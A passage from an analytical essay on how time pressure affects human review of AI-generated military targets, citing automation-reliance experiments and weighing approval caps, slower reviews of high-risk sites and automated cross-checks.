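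Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether the two faces were the same person, then saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after two-second views, against 14.8% after ten-second views. This may only be because their first answers were worse, so they had more to correct. The rise in accepted machine errors was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time.

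| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Little or no time pressure | Strong time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Over-reliance on wrong advice | 41% | 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | Over-reliance on wrong advice | 36% | 44% (not significant) |
| Shaw and Nave | Wrong answers followed, when consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% (no reliable difference) |
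| Hua and colleagues | Relative fall in accuracy after wrong advice | 31% | 44% (not significant) |

Other studies are similarly mixed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that time pressure raised an index of reliance on AI advice from 0.49 to 0.55 in a pathology task. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that people under time pressure did not depend more on an aid that was 85% reliable, and notes that earlier studies that found a difference had hurried people much more. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure made people use advice less appropriately, whereas the threat of losing money made them spend 40% longer on their first decision.

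These experiments gave people seconds or about a minute to solve a small puzzle, so they are closer to the 20-second reviews described in the Lavender reports than to a half-hour review. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those reports were probably inaccurate. None of the experiments tested soldiers or a full shift of target files.

In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked against the clock, they kept hurrying after it was gone. If analysts do the same, a commander who relaxes the pace after the frantic first week of a long war may have to retrain them to get careful reviews again.

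### The case for speed

Supporters of faster targeting argue that slow decisions also cost lives. A rocket launcher that fires on a town or on friendly troops may move within minutes. If it stays for 10 minutes and the review takes 12, the crew escapes and can fire again. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said that AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, and Defense One explains that this lets US forces move faster than an enemy can react. John Cogbill, a general at the XVIII Airborne Corps, told a conference that the corps's exercises began as a way to pass targets digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain" (MeriTalk, 2024).

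According to the War on the Rocks essay, supporters also believe that Western forces accept a disadvantage that ends in defeat if they don't match their adversaries' pace. The essay calls this reasoning incomplete rather than wrong. It argues that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at this tempo and should redesign it.

Even a fleeting target can require slow thought. In the essay's example, intelligence has found an enemy commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths, and he is about to leave for an unknown place. A strike would be lawful, but he is close to a site of great cultural significance and is taking part in secret ceasefire talks, which his death would almost certainly end. Software can shorten the search for him and the choice of munition, leaving more time for this decision, but it cannot determine how much the talks are worth.

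Checking can also use up the time that AI saves. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes this argument about nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Suppose AI detects a launch four minutes sooner than the old method, but officers need six minutes to confirm the warning, so they have two minutes less than before. This is a real danger when nobody can follow the system's reasoning, but a fair comparison must include the time officers already spend confirming conventional warnings.

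### When haste is a choice

Amoroso and colleagues contrast this inherent shortage of time with an induced one, which an organisation creates by making people keep up with the machine. Their example is Gaza, where an anonymous Israeli source told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". An analyst judged this way does worse by stopping to check, even if the target is a house that will still be there next week.

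There is time to check most buildings before striking them. If one analyst spent two hours on each of 1,000 fixed targets, the work would take about a year, and ten analysts could finish it in five weeks. The records would age before a war, so each target would need a recheck shortly before the strikes. At 10 minutes per target, that would take 167 hours, which 20 people with six hours a day could complete in a day and a half. Real target lists are longer and need regular updating, but armed forces have years to do this work.

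Supporters of speed can argue that a surprise attack on many sites at once protects aircrew by destroying air defences before they can fire. That justifies a fast first day of strikes, but the targets can still be reviewed slowly beforehand. The exceptions are when war comes without warning or when diplomacy collapses and leaves only days, as it did before the strikes on Iran. Even then, a commander can usually postpone strikes on buildings that pose no immediate threat and have the reviewers concentrate on the other targets.

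Defense One blames the Minab strike on a process that moved faster than people could verify it. Haste probably contributed, but more time alone would not have prevented the strike, because reviews done at peacetime speed had already missed the false record.

### Caps, slower reviews and automatic checks

A cap on approvals would base the number of targets on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes 20 minutes and 20 reviewers each have six hours, they can handle 360 targets a day, and commanders would plan for that number. The cap would also weaken the incentive to approve as many targets as possible. It should count rejections too, since they also take time. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule in targeting, and a reviewer could still approve a day's 18 targets in six minutes. The rule would also need an exception for launchers that are about to fire, which commanders might apply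 too broadly.

Slower review of selected cases has slightly more evidence behind it. Swaroop and colleagues grouped participants working under time pressure by how much they over-relied on an AI's advice. On hard questions, those who over-relied most were right 55% of the time when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others gained nothing from the delay. This was an exploratory analysis of people solving puzzles, so the finding still needs to be tested. Over-reliance in the first half of a session also predicted over-reliance in the second, which suggests that supervisors could use seeded errors to find the analysts who most need slowing down.

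With 20 reviewers and six hours each, a force has 120 hours for 1,000 targets. If it spends an hour on each of 50 high-risk sites, the other 950 still get about four and a half minutes each instead of seven. Choosing the 50 is difficult. The War on the Rocks essay warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A list of schools and hospitals would not have included the building in Minab, which the database described as military. Sorting by how much harm a mistake could do works better than sorting by how doubtful the file looks. A large weapon aimed at any building in a town would then call for a slow review, however certain the record seems. If that covers 300 of the 1,000 targets, an hour for each is impossible, and the force must add reviewers or strike fewer sites.

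Automatic cross-checks could examine every target and send only the anomalies to people. The same essay proposes using AI as a permanent "red team", a critic that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong and the software flags 15 of them, along with 49 of the 980 correct ones. At 30 minutes each, the 64 flagged files take 32 hours to review, which leaves 88 of the 120 hours for everything else. At 10,000 targets a day and the same flagging rate, review would take 320 hours, far more than the time available, so reviewers would again have to choose which warnings to ignore.

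The other five wrong targets would have no flag, and reviewers might approve them faster than before. Maven's new checks pose the same risk.
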